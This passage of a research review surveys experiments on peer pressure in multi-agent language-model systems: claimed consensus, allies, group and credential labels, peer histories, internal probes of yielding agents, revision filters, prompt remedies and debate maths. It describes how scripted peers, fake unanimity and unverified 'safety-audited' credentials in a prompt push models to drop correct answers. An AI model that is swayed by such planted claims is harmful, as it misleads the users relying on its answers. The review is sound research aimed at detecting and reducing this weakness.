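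Rajasekaran and Vasileiou varied only the number of scripted participants, who always agreed with one another. For words the models already used unprompted, one participant shifted the models' choices by 22 points on average, and ten shifted them by 49. Nearly all of the increase came by the fifth participant, and for GPT-6 Sol the shift was smaller with ten than with five. Asch found a similar levelling off in people. However, a single opponent hardly moved his subjects, whereas a single participant had almost half the effect of ten on these models.

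*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) reports a much sharper threshold, but it comes partly from the experiment's design. The task was to find an identifier by linking three facts scattered among log entries, and every prompt also offered a wrong identifier as a preliminary guess. The experimenters placed this task inside text from three benchmarks: questions for AI assistants, software issues and long conversations. In most conditions, the prompt also said that a team of named models would audit the answer, though these auditors never wrote anything. When there were two or more auditors, the prompt said they had all agreed on the wrong identifier.

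| Model and background text | No auditors | One, no opinion given | Two, agreed on the wrong answer | Five, agreed on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, assistant questions | 100% | 96% | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, software issues | 100% | 97% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, conversations | 98% | 25% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, assistant questions | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software issues | 100% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
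| Gemini 3.1 Pro, conversations | 87% | 83% | 59% | 76% |

The percentages are the models' accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never adopted the wrong identifier, no matter how many auditors there were, and its accuracy stayed within two percentage points of its starting level.

Shehata and Li infer that GPT-5.4 has a limit of two auditors, beyond which it stops following its own reasoning. But the prompt also first claimed a consensus at two auditors. They never tested a single auditor who endorsed the wrong identifier, which might have been enough. Results did not worsen and mostly improved when the number rose from two to five, though the mix of auditors also changed. The results show that a claimed consensus can badly mislead some frontier models, but they provide little evidence of how many peers it takes.

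### Allies

Most of Asch's subjects resisted the majority when just one partner answered truthfully. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whether the same is true of twelve open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model faced seven scripted peers on nine tasks, which included a text version of Asch's lines, school and university science questions, and logic puzzles. The peers gave only the letter of their answer, without reasons. The experimenters kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly alone, asked them again in a fresh conversation, and counted how often it chose the peers' wrong answer.

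With all seven peers wrong, the models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3 percent of cases on average. Soffer and colleagues compare this with roughly 32 percent for people, a figure from Asch's 1951 report that is slightly lower than the one Asch published in 1955. In that experiment, one ally reduced the human rate to about 5.5 percent. The models' rates depended on how many of the seven peers gave the correct answer:

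| Models | No allies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 4 billion parameters) | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| Medium (7 to 14 billion) | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| Large (27 billion and over) | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Small, told to reason first | 14.3% | 14.7% | 13.7% | 11.5% | 9.9% |

Only the two small models came near the human rate of conformity, and no group's rate dropped at the first ally as the human rate does. The large models resisted a little more with each ally. The small and medium models hardly changed until the two sides were close to even, as though they were counting answers. Five of the twelve models conformed more with one ally than with none, and Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose by 9.6 points. Soffer and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a correct ally increased conformity in most of the models tested,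 so the effect is probably not specific to their prompt.

It is unclear why a correct answer would push a model toward the wrong one. In practice, a designer can't protect a small agent by planting one honest dissenter in its group. In the chest problem, agent 1 still has agent 2's support after reading the others' answers, but that support might not help a 7-billion-parameter model at all.

Telling the models to reason before answering halved the average rate with no allies, from 13.3 to 6.7 percent. For the large models, it fell to 2.6 percent. In the small models, reasoning also made the rate decline gradually with each added ally. With four allies, however, the small models chose the wrong answer in 9.9 percent of cases when they reasoned, compared with 3.5 percent when they didn't. Since the wrong answer no longer had a majority, some of those errors are probably ordinary reasoning mistakes.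 Soffer and colleagues had no re-ask control to separate such mistakes from conformity.

### The agent's own uncertainty

Models yield more on questions they find hard. An early test, *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), adapted Asch's experiment to question answering. According to Soffer and colleagues, it found that models conformed more on subjects where they were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 across the 57 subjects of a large academic benchmark, and when they were less confident in their first answer. In their own experiment, Soffer and colleagues ranked the nine tasks for each model by how badly the other eleven models did on them. Models tended to conform more on the tasks ranked harder.

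Part of this pattern may come from lucky guesses. A model that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and when it is right, the experiment counts the question as one the model can solve. Any change in the prompt could then lead the model to a different answer. Models make more lucky guesses on hard tasks, so these tasks would show more harmful revision even if peers had no special influence on uncertain agents.

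This objection applies less to the word choices in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment, because repeated sampling averages out luck. When a question included the model's favourite word, the shift was 30 points toward an alternative close in meaning and 24 points toward one somewhat further away. When the question left out the favourite and offered a choice between those two alternatives, the shift was 43 points. The frontier models were therefore easier to sway when they had no strong preference among the options.

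*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) approached uncertainty through the strength of the evidence. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, had to choose between two diagnoses, two legal verdicts or two investments that were equally likely at the start. Each model received one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, and the prompt stated how often each was right. If a clue or an adviser is right with probability q, a rational reader should move its log odds by

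ln( q / (1 − q) )

toward the option indicated. The experimenters estimated how much weight the models gave each source, where 1 is the rational weight.

| Task | Accuracy of each source (q) | Weight on the private clue | Weight on human advisers | Weight on AI advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.55 | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| Medical | 0.667 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Investment | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

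In the legal task, where every source was barely better than chance, the models gave advisers' answers about one and a half times the weight those answers deserved. When one adviser contradicted the private clue, leaving the evidence exactly balanced, the models followed the clue in 40 percent of legal cases, 54 percent of medical cases and 61 percent of investment cases. The paper interprets this as a shift toward something like normative influence under high uncertainty.

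The models may simply have discounted weak advice too little, which would be an error in handling evidence and wouldn't require a wish for approval. Multiplying each weight by the log odds shows how far one adviser moved the models: 0.31 in the legal task, 0.46 in the medical task and 0.60 in the investment task. Advisers had the least effect in the legal task, where uncertainty was greatest. The three tasks also differ in subject, so the effect of q can't be separated from the effect of asking about law.

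### Who the peers are

Soffer and colleagues also told the models which group they and their peers belonged to. One version used meaningless labels, Group Blue and Group Green. Another distinguished AI assistants from humans, and a third distinguished the model's own family from GPT models. With no labels, the models adopted the unanimous wrong answer in 13.3 percent of cases, as before.

| Groups | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
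|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

People react to group membership in the same direction as language-model agents, but much more strongly. In a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues use as their template, conformity was 32 percent without groups, 58 percent when the majority came from the subject's own group and 8 percent when it came from another group.

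The models discounted outsiders more than they favoured insiders. The discount was largest for the colour groups, where reputation can't explain it. The discount for GPT peers is harder to interpret, because GPT was always the other family and the models may simply be reacting to that name. The fall for human peers and the rise for the model's own family could both be due to chance.

When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, adding one outsider who gave the correct answer raised average conformity across the three kinds of group from 16.7 to 21.4 percent. Credentials had a larger effect than groups. A wrong majority that the prompt described as safety-aligned or safety-audited won over the models in 19.6 percent of cases, compared with 6.2 percent for a majority without the credential. Conformity was highest in the experiment, at 35.8 percent, when the model and the wrong majority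 both had the credential and the one correct peer lacked it. Nothing in the prompt verified these credentials, so anyone who can write a peer's description can gain influence this way.

Shehata and Li also found a same-family effect, but a less consistent one. With five auditors and text from assistant questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 64 percent of the time when all the auditors were Gemini models and 80 percent when all were GPT models. With text from software issues, GPT-5.4 was more easily misled by its own family, scoring 29 percent against GPT auditors and 47 percent against Claude auditors. But with text from assistant questions, it did better against GPT auditors, scoring 62 percent, than against Claude auditors, where it scored 43 percent.

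Both experiments show that a name can change how much a model yields, but they don't establish that models generally yield more to their own family. Ten of Soffer's twelve models conformed more to a same-family majority than to an unlabelled one, but the average increase was only about three points. Shehata and Li's experiment also confounds family with reputation, since a model of any family may rate Claude above GPT. The order of the names mattered too. With one Claude and two GPT auditors and text from software issues, GPT-5.4 scored 22 percent when Claude came first and 40 percent when Claude came second.

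Reasoning removed most of the group effects in Soffer's experiment. When the models reasoned first, they yielded to a wrong majority from their own group in 8.1 percent of cases and to one from another group in 5.6 percent. Neither rate differed reliably from the 6.7 percent without labels, though a small difference remained for the colours. Reasoning may also explain why the nine models in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* gave human and AI advisers the same weight, since they were prompted to reason step by step.

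### Trust earned from a record

A peer's past answers should be a better guide to its reliability than a label. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, built a benchmark called KAIROS to test how models use such a record. It simulates a quiz in which the model sees earlier questions with its own and its peers' answers. The experimenters set how often each peer had agreed with the model, from never to always, which they call the peer's trust level. On the current question, each peer either repeated the model's original answer or opposed it. The opposing answer could be a tempting wrong one, an implausible wrong one or, if the model had been wrong, the correct one.

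KAIROS measures how often a model corrects a wrong answer (utility) and how often it keeps a right one (resistance). Song and colleagues report that models typically lost more right answers than they gained. The design makes this likely, because on average only one peer in three gave the correct answer. The trust level measures how often a peer agrees with the model, not how often the peer is right, so a peer can have full trust even if it makes the same mistakes as the model.

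*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) used accuracy instead. One peer had answered five earlier questions correctly, and the other had answered them all wrongly. The experimenters trained two 3-billion-parameter models to answer new questions with this history in view. They then had the reliable peer answer wrongly and the unreliable one answer correctly. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. Across the eight combinations of model, task and prompt, accuracy fell by at most 11 points and sometimes rose. When both peers were wrong, it fell by 30 to 68 points. The models relied heavily on the peers' current answers and barely used their past ones.

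Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two steps. The model first wrote a profile of each peer from the history alone, then answered the new question with access to the profiles but not the history. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on coding questions from 50.0 to 75.7 percent when the peers gave only their answers.

Larger models benefited too. In a harder test, one of four peers was always right and the other three gave wrong answers with plausible reasoning. When the prompt showed only the peers' final answers, Gemini 3 Flash's score on general academic questions rose from 84.4 percent without the history to 97.8 percent after profiling its peers. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 90 to 100 percent on graduate-level science, though that test had only 40 questions.

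An agent that can recognise a reliable peer from its record is better protected against the other peers, but more easily misled when the reliable one goes wrong. After Gemini 3 Flash had profiled its peers, switching their roles cut its accuracy by more than 40 points. BenchForm's Trust protocol exploits the same weakness, and there too the larger models were the ones that a good record misled.

### Votes with no right answer

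In Bito and colleagues' fruit votes, following others can't make a model more accurate. The prompt named the voters, and in some runs it also stated whether the vote would count in a performance review. Five of the six models conformed more when it would count. In other runs, the peers were either regular teammates or strangers the model would never meet again, and four models conformed more to the teammates. Llama-3.1-70B could not conform more, because it already followed its peers every time in the named ballot.

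Bito and colleagues also gave one speaker a history of others agreeing with it in past meetings on unrelated matters. Four of the six models followed this endorsed speaker more often than one without that history. The researchers then gave another speaker a shirt of the same colour as the endorsed speaker's. Three models followed this speaker more than one in another colour, one followed it less, and two never followed either. The shirt result is weak, but the first result means that a few scripted endorsements could give an agent extra influence over later votes.

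Models can also disagree with their peers on questions of opinion. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, asked models yes-or-no questions about topics such as green energy and told them what share of their peers had given the opposite answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash usually held its view until more than 70 percent of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini changed its answer when only a minority disagreed. The share of disagreeing peers needed to change a model's answer also depended on whether it started from yes or no.

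These findings don't reveal an agent's motive for yielding, and asking the models doesn't help much. Weng and colleagues questioned two models about 514 answers that had changed after the peers spoke in the BenchForm protocols. Llama3-70B's replies acknowledged the peers' influence in 160 of 254 cases, while Qwen2-72B's did so in only 7 of 260.

### Differences between models

Larger models usually yield less, mainly because they can solve more of the questions. Among the twelve models Soffer tested, size had a 0.95 correlation with the share of questions a model could solve alone. The correlation between size and conformity was only −0.47, which could be chance with so few models, but it strengthened to −0.78 when the models reasoned first. Without reasoning, models of 27 billion parameters or more exceeded 20 percent conformity in only two of 36 combinations of model and task. Smaller models'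 conformity ranged from almost zero on tasks they could solve to more than 60 percent on tasks they couldn't.

Difficulty affects yielding in both small and large models. A single ally consistently helped only the large models, and a record of good answers increased yielding mainly in those models too. Soffer's results for group labels are averaged over all twelve models, and the frontier models that Shehata and Li tested responded differently from one another to such labels. Size can't explain everything among frontier models, where an asserted consensus misled GPT-5.4 most of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never.

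The same model can conform rarely in one experiment and often in another. Llama-3.1-8B did not respond to its peers in the fruit votes. It adopted the majority's wrong answer in at most 17 percent of cases in Soffer's experiment, and it gave up 35 percent of its right answers under BenchForm's Wrong Guidance. When Qu and colleagues showed it six peers with wrong answers after it had given its own, it gave up 80 percent. These experiments differ in their questions, in their prompts and in whether the model could see its earlier answer, so a conformity rate from one of them can't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

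## What happens inside an agent that yields, and whether harmful changes can be blocked

Asking a model why it changed its answer reveals little, but researchers can also examine what the network computes while it answers. A language model has a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, called the internal state, at every position in the text. The state after the last layer determines the next word. When an agent changes its answer from 595 to 560, its internal state might still contain some trace of 595 or of the steps that led to it.

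### Reading a premise that nobody states

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) first tried to read out the option letter that a yielding agent had abandoned. To test this readout, they ordered agents to report a particular letter regardless of their own choice. The readout did not rank the agent's own letter first in any of 1,000 cases, so it missed a known difference between what agents chose and what they reported. Ni and Zou looked for a step in the reasoning instead.

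Ni and Zou ask questions that take two steps. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, a model has to get from the building to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. They call the middle step, Spain, the bridge. The agent first answers alone, then sees three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and answers again. Nobody writes the word "Spain", so if it is detectable in the agent's state just before the second answer, the network must have computed it.

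Ni and Zou read the state with two tools. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the state at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, to rank every word fragment in the vocabulary. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first multiplies the state by a matrix that estimates how changes at that layer affect the last layer, on average over ordinary text, before applying the same output step. The score is how often the bridge ranks among the top 100 of more than 128,000 fragments, minus how often a control does, such as a country unrelated to the question.

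The table gives J-lens scores for agents that adopted the peers' wrong answer. For the last two columns, the agent's first answer was replaced in the prompt with a note that an answer had been submitted.

| Model | Gave in | Bridge score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge score, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
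| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that gave in still represented the bridge to the answer they had abandoned. The logit lens scored at most 0.06 on the same agents. When the first answer was hidden, the bridge appeared in all four models, so the network can compute it from the question alone. Ni and Zou stress that representing a premise is not the same as believing it. But the results do mean that an agent can compute a step toward the right answer while stating the wrong one.

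A low score is not evidence that the agent has dropped its premise, although a high score is still informative. In another control, a coordinator simply ordered agents to go along with their peers, and nobody tried to persuade them. The score still fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other models. Llama's score of 0.03 therefore does not show that its peers persuaded it. Llama's score was also higher in live debate, at 0.20 among the 29 agents that moved from a right answer to a peer's wrong one.

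Ni and Zou advise against ranking the models. Qwen3.5-4B conformed least and retained most, and Llama did the reverse, but the two models in between don't fit this pattern. The comparison also mixes different questions, layers and prompt formats.

To test whether the retained bridge still affects the answer, Ni and Zou artificially strengthened it in agents that had given in. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent when they strengthened an unrelated bridge. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 19 and 9 percent, a much less certain difference, and the intervention did almost nothing in Gemma and Llama. They chose the best strength after seeing the results, so even the Qwen figures are exploratory.

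Reading internal states did not produce a better vote either. In every model, the most common stated answer in the first round of live debate was at least as accurate as the most common answer inferred from the J-lens. Hiding an agent's first answer raised conformity from 8 to 89 percent in Qwen3.5-4B but lowered it in Llama. This result is more practical because a designer can directly control whether that answer is hidden.

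### Where peer pressure acts in the network

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, traced how the peers' text reaches the answer. They used 400 humanities questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly and confidently when alone. Three scripted peers, named after other models, argued for the same wrong option, and a closing line stated that all three agreed. A prompt then forced an immediate choice, and the study counted the model as yielding if its state at layer 25 was closer to its typical state for the wrong option than for the right one. By this internal proxy for the answer, the model yielded on 76 percent of the questions, well above the rate for one insistent user.

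They then ran the model on each question with and without the peers' text, and copied the state at the answer position from the run without it into the run with it, one layer at a time. Copying the state at layer 12 or earlier had no effect, because later layers reintroduced the peers' influence. Copying it at layer 14 began to restore the probability of the right answer, and copying it at layer 18 or later restored about 97 percent of the lost probability. The peers' text therefore lowers the probability of the right answer between layers 14 and 18, out of 32. Attention, the part of each layer that carries information from one position in the text to another, accounted for nearly all of this effect. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern at the same layers.

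Kumarappan and Mujoo also decomposed the state into separate features and, on 50 questions, reset some of them to the values they had without peer input. Resetting the features that the peers' text had weakened cut the probability of the wrong answer by 16 points, while resetting those it had strengthened cut it by only 2. They conclude that peer pressure suppresses ordinary reasoning rather than switching on a special mechanism for agreeing. But resetting both kinds raised the probability of the right answer by only 3.5 points, and most of the other probability taken from the wrong answer went to other wrong options, so these features don't contain the lost answer.

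The paper's title refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training that many researchers blame for sycophancy. Base models haven't had this training and have learned only to continue text. The table compares how often base models and their instruction-tuned versions yield on questions that each model answered confidently when alone.

| Family | Named peers, base | Named peers, tuned | Text shown as the model's own replies, base | Text shown as the model's own replies, tuned |
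|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9% | 75.8% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.2% | 87.2% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.5% | 15.2% | 56.9% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8% | 8.3% | 92.1% | 43.2% |

On questions that both versions of a model could answer, the base model yielded at least as often as the tuned one in 10 of 12 comparisons, and both exceptions were Mistral. So models can yield to peers without any training on human feedback. The effect of tuning seems to depend on the model family, since it made Gemma yield much less often and Mistral more often. Tuning includes more than human feedback, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the feedback.

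Replacing one of the three wrong peers with one who argued for the right answer had a large effect:

| Where the peers' text appears | Three wrong peers | Two wrong, one correct |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 75.8% | 5.3% |
| As the model's own earlier replies | 97.8% | 24.5% |
| As the output of a tool | 97.8% | 44.3% |

A dissenter who gave the right answer without an argument produced 80 to 90 percent of this reduction. Kumarappan and Mujoo also copied the internal state at layers 14 to 18 from the run with a dissenter into the run without one. This raised the probability of the right answer from 0.18 to 0.60, so the dissenter seems to act on the same layers.

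This is far more than a single ally achieved for models of similar size in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues. The swap removes a wrong peer as well as adding a right one, and a dissenter also rules out the claim that everyone agrees. When the peers' arguments appeared without names, adding that claim alone, in a line saying that all three agreed, raised the yield rate from 36 to 81 percent.

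Kumarappan and Mujoo recommend building dissent into multi-agent systems, but their dissenter always gave the right answer, which a designer usually doesn't know. They also tested warnings in the prompt. The best one was an instruction to be sceptical of claims about what other models had said, which cut the yield rate from 76 to 11 percent. When the prompt stated the wrong answer without mentioning any peers, the same warning cut the rate only from 64 to 50 percent.

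### Why a filter must know whether the first answer was right

A system could let agents revise their answers and then block the harmful revisions. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, argues that blocking them is no easier than knowing which answers were right in the first place.

Take only the cases in which an agent changed its answer, so that a(1) ≠ a(0). If the first answer a(0) was the correct answer t, the new one must be wrong and the revision is harmful. If a(0) was wrong, the revision can't be harmful. For any information S available to the filter,

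P( harmful | S, revised ) = P( a(0) = t | S, revised ).

A score that picks out harmful revisions therefore picks out correct first answers equally well. If S contains only signals from the model itself, such as its stated confidence or internal state, the filter is limited by how well those signals reveal whether the model was right. Hu calls this self-knowledge.

Hu measures it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful revision scores higher than a randomly chosen non-harmful one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

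Suppose a filter scores five revisions by the agent's confidence, from 1 to 10, in its first answer. Three harmful revisions score 9, 7 and 5, and two beneficial ones score 8 and 4. There are six ways to pair a harmful revision with a beneficial one, and the harmful revision scores higher in four of them, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Blocking every revision that scores 5 or more keeps all three right answers but also blocks one of the two corrections.

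Hu tested six families of open-weight models on school science questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The best signal of whether a first answer was right had an AUROC between 0.64 (Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA) and 0.89 (Qwen2.5-7B on science). Larger models did not do better. For Qwen2.5-72B, the AUROC was 0.81 on science and 0.67 on TruthfulQA. One filter based on confidence blocked 95 percent of harmful revisions, but it also blocked most of the beneficial ones.

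A classifier that read Qwen2.5-7B's written justifications for its revisions did about as well as guessing, with an AUROC of 0.46. In many debates, an agent's answer changes before it writes its reasons, which may explain this result. Batra and colleagues forced Qwen3.5-9B to pick an answer before it had written any reasons. Among the cases in which its answer changed, the forced choice already matched the new answer 65.4 percent of the time in debate, compared with 22.3 percent when the model reconsidered alone.

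Hu also tried to make models more likely to keep their correct answers by steering, which here means adding a vector to the model's internal state. The vector was the average difference between its states when its first answer was right and when it was wrong. Hu reports that harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together, but steering had little effect at moderate strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmful rate changed by at most 1.3 points over the range in which Hu found the two effects equivalent, so that result is weak evidence that they move together. At the highest strength, steering cut Qwen2.5-3B's harmful revisions by 63 points and its beneficial ones by 30, with no comparable effect in Llama. Hu rejects this setting because it loses so many corrections, but it was somewhat selective in Qwen and might be worth using where most first answers are right.

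The identity is hard to dispute, but it leaves room for useful filters. The measured AUROCs are only the best that Hu found, so a better probe could raise them. Even an imperfect filter can help. In the example with five revisions, accepting every change leaves two right answers, rejecting every change leaves three, and the filter leaves four. The identity also treats a switch between two wrong answers the same as a correction, and a filter could do better by telling them apart.

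The most important way around this argument is that the information S can come from outside the model. If an agent can run a program, look up a source or check a proof, S includes the result, and the filter can be much better than one based on the model's self-knowledge. But the agent needs an actual way to check, even when the task has exact answers. On two sets of mathematics problems with such answers, the models' own signals had AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.85, because nobody had given the models a way to check.

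### The price of resistance

Hu's argument concerns filters that act after a revision. Most proposed remedies are instructions that an agent reads beforehand, and they face a similar difficulty. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested six remedies on 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered alone, then again after seeing the answers of four scripted peers. The study measured resistance, the share of right answers that a model keeps when all the peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers that it corrects when all the peers are right.

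The table gives averages over the 23 models on MMLU, a broad set of academic questions, and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. In Devil's Advocate, one of the four peers gives a different wrong answer from the other three.

| Remedy | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 59.6% | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| Devil's Advocate | 76.4% | 55.9% | 40.3% | 66.3% |
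| Question Distillation: ignore how the others framed their answers | 80.0% | 53.8% | 44.9% | 64.6% |
| Empowered Persona: you are a confident, independent expert | 79.4% | 50.1% | 49.1% | 59.2% |
| Reflection: reconsider the question on its own merits | 82.8% | 44.3% | 49.4% | 54.0% |
| Anchored Reconsideration: change only for a specific reason | 79.8% | 48.9% | 45.7% | 58.8% |
| Reasoning first: work through the question step by step | 77.5% | 61.8% | 45.8% | 60.0% |

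On MMLU, Reflection increased resistance the most, by 7.9 points, but reduced receptivity by 15.3 points. It therefore improves accuracy only if right agents face wrong groups nearly twice as often as wrong agents face right ones. Hussain and Nielbo wrote Anchored Reconsideration to avoid this tradeoff, but it still reduced receptivity by 10.7 points while increasing resistance by 4.9.

The first six rows lie close to a straight line on each dataset, with an R² of 0.80 to 0.90, although six points are too few to show much about the line's exact shape. The trade-off also appears when no remedy is applied. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, models kept only 17.8 percent of their right answers when peers were wrong and accepted 94.3 percent of peers' correct answers, as one would expect of agents with almost no way to check a fact.

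Devil's Advocate barely improved resistance and lowered it in 14 of the 23 models on MMLU. But when the dissenter gave the correct answer, conformity to the wrong majority fell from 22.8 to 15.3 percent. Dissent apparently protects an agent only when the dissenter is right.

Qu and colleagues found much the same with smaller models. Asking a model to reconsider after it had seen its peers' answers reduced both helpful and harmful revisions. Step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful revisions only when every peer was wrong.

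In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, reasoning first was the only remedy that raised both average resistance and average receptivity on MMLU, though neither gain was statistically clear. The gains came from 20 of the 57 subjects, such as mathematics, physics and accounting, in which a model can work out the answer. In those subjects, resistance rose from 70.7 to 77.9 percent and receptivity from 62.9 to 72.5 percent. Neither changed much in the other subjects, which mostly require recall. Reasoning helps only when the model can complete the derivation correctly. On GPQA, where models can in principle derive many answers but got only 37 percent right, reasoning raised resistance but lowered receptivity, as the other remedies did.

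Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after they had seen the overall pattern, which could have biased the result. A rater who knew only their written criterion sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, so they applied it consistently, but the finding still needs to be tested on new questions.

### Training for both kinds of persuasion

An earlier experiment suggests that training can also lift an agent above the line, although Hussain and Nielbo argue that only new information can. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models discuss trivia questions, with several alternative replies at each turn. They scored every reply by how many correct answers it led to and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring ones. The training data contained equal numbers of cases where the agent should hold firm and where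 it should give way.

Llama-3.1-70B originally kept 54.5 percent of its right answers under misleading arguments and accepted 61.5 percent of corrections. After it was trained to do both, it kept 80.4 percent and accepted 68.7 percent. A version trained only to resist accepted 13.7 percent of corrections and kept fewer right answers than the original model.

This doesn't contradict Hu. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues predicted with 96 percent accuracy whether a smaller Llama model with the same training would switch answers, using the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. Training had apparently taught the model to compare the two and choose the more plausible. An untrained model has much of the same knowledge but doesn't fully use it when someone disagrees, so it performs below the limit set by its self-knowledge. The test dialogues came from the same process and trivia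 collection as the training data, which probably inflates the result. But the benefit carried over to a different set of questions when the 70-billion-parameter model debated a weaker partner. Its training made the pair's accuracy depend much less on which model spoke first.

Training on real debates also seems to help. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models trained with peers' responses gave more accurate final answers than models trained without them in 7 of 8 comparisons. In one comparison on competition mathematics, accuracy was 57.8 percent with peers' responses and 51.5 percent without.

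### Adding information before the revision

A designer who can't retrain a model can still change the information an agent has when it decides. One simple rule is never to present a group as more united than it is. In Hu's experiments, agents abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when a wrong panel was unanimous as when the panel was mixed. However, Qu and colleagues found that a mixed group corrects fewer mistakes than a unanimously right one. Peer profiles like those in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues can also help, as long as the reliable peers stay reliable.

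Hu also had an agent state in advance what would justify changing its answer. Of 76 harmful revisions by Qwen2.5-7B, about 37 percent broke the agent's own rule, so a monitor could have flagged them. But the agent revised about as often as before, and a copy of the same model judged whether it had broken the rule, so the method is at most promising.

The strongest safeguard should be evidence that depends on neither the agent nor its peers. Hussain and Nielbo predict that looking up a source or calling a tool would raise both resistance and receptivity even where reasoning fails, but they did not test this. Arithmetic is easy to check this way. In the chest problem, a calculator returns 595 for 175 + 140 + 280, regardless of how many agents have answered 560.

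## What rounds of debate do to accuracy and independence

In most debates the agents have no calculator, so they can rely only on one another's answers and reasons. In Choi and colleagues' mathematical model of such an exchange, debate does not make the agents more accurate on average.

### Why accuracy can stay constant

In the model, an agent's belief about a question is a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer, which work like counts of evidence. Write α(1) for the count of the correct answer and S for the sum of all the counts. To answer, the agent first draws a set of probabilities at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1, with the counts as its parameters. It then picks an answer according to those probabilities. Averaged over both steps, the agent is right with probability

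p = α(1) / S.

In each round of debate, the agent sees n answers, including its own, and adds one to the matching count for each. If all the agents start with the same belief, each of these answers is right with probability p, so on average np of them are right. The agent's expected chance of being right after the update is therefore

( α(1) + np ) / ( S + n ) = ( pS + np ) / ( S + n ) = p.

The agents' accuracy behaves like a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A particular debate can make the agents more or less accurate, but over many debates the gains and losses cancel out.

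Suppose three agents face a question with two options, and each starts with the counts (2, 1), two for the correct answer and one for the wrong one. Each is right with probability 2/3. They answer, read all three answers and update their counts:

| Correct first answers | Probability | New counts | New chance that an agent is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8/27 | (5, 1) | 5/6 |
| 2 | 12/27 | (4, 2) | 4/6 |
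| 1 | 6/27 | (3, 3) | 3/6 |
| 0 | 1/27 | (2, 4) | 2/6 |

Weighted by the probabilities, the last column averages 2/3, the same as each agent's accuracy before the debate. Skipping the debate and taking a majority vote on the first answers is more accurate. The vote is right whenever two or three agents are right, which has a probability of 8/27 + 12/27 = 20/27, or 74 percent.

A vote after the debate does slightly worse than that. If each agent is now right with probability q, a vote of three is right with probability 3q² − 2q³, and averaging this over the four rows gives 72 percent. All three agents have read the same answers, so their errors are now correlated. The chance that all three are wrong rises from 3.7 to 5.7 percent, even though no agent has become less accurate on average.

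Voting gains much more from extra agents. Choi and colleagues show that if N agents answer independently and each is right with probability p above 1/2, the majority is right with probability at least

1 − exp( −2N (p − 1/2)² ).

If 100 agents vote independently between two options and each has a 2/3 chance of being right, the majority will be right at least 99.6 percent of the time. With more than two options, each agent only has to be more likely to pick the correct answer than any other single answer. But if a wrong answer is the most likely pick, a large vote will almost always choose it.

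### What the model assumes

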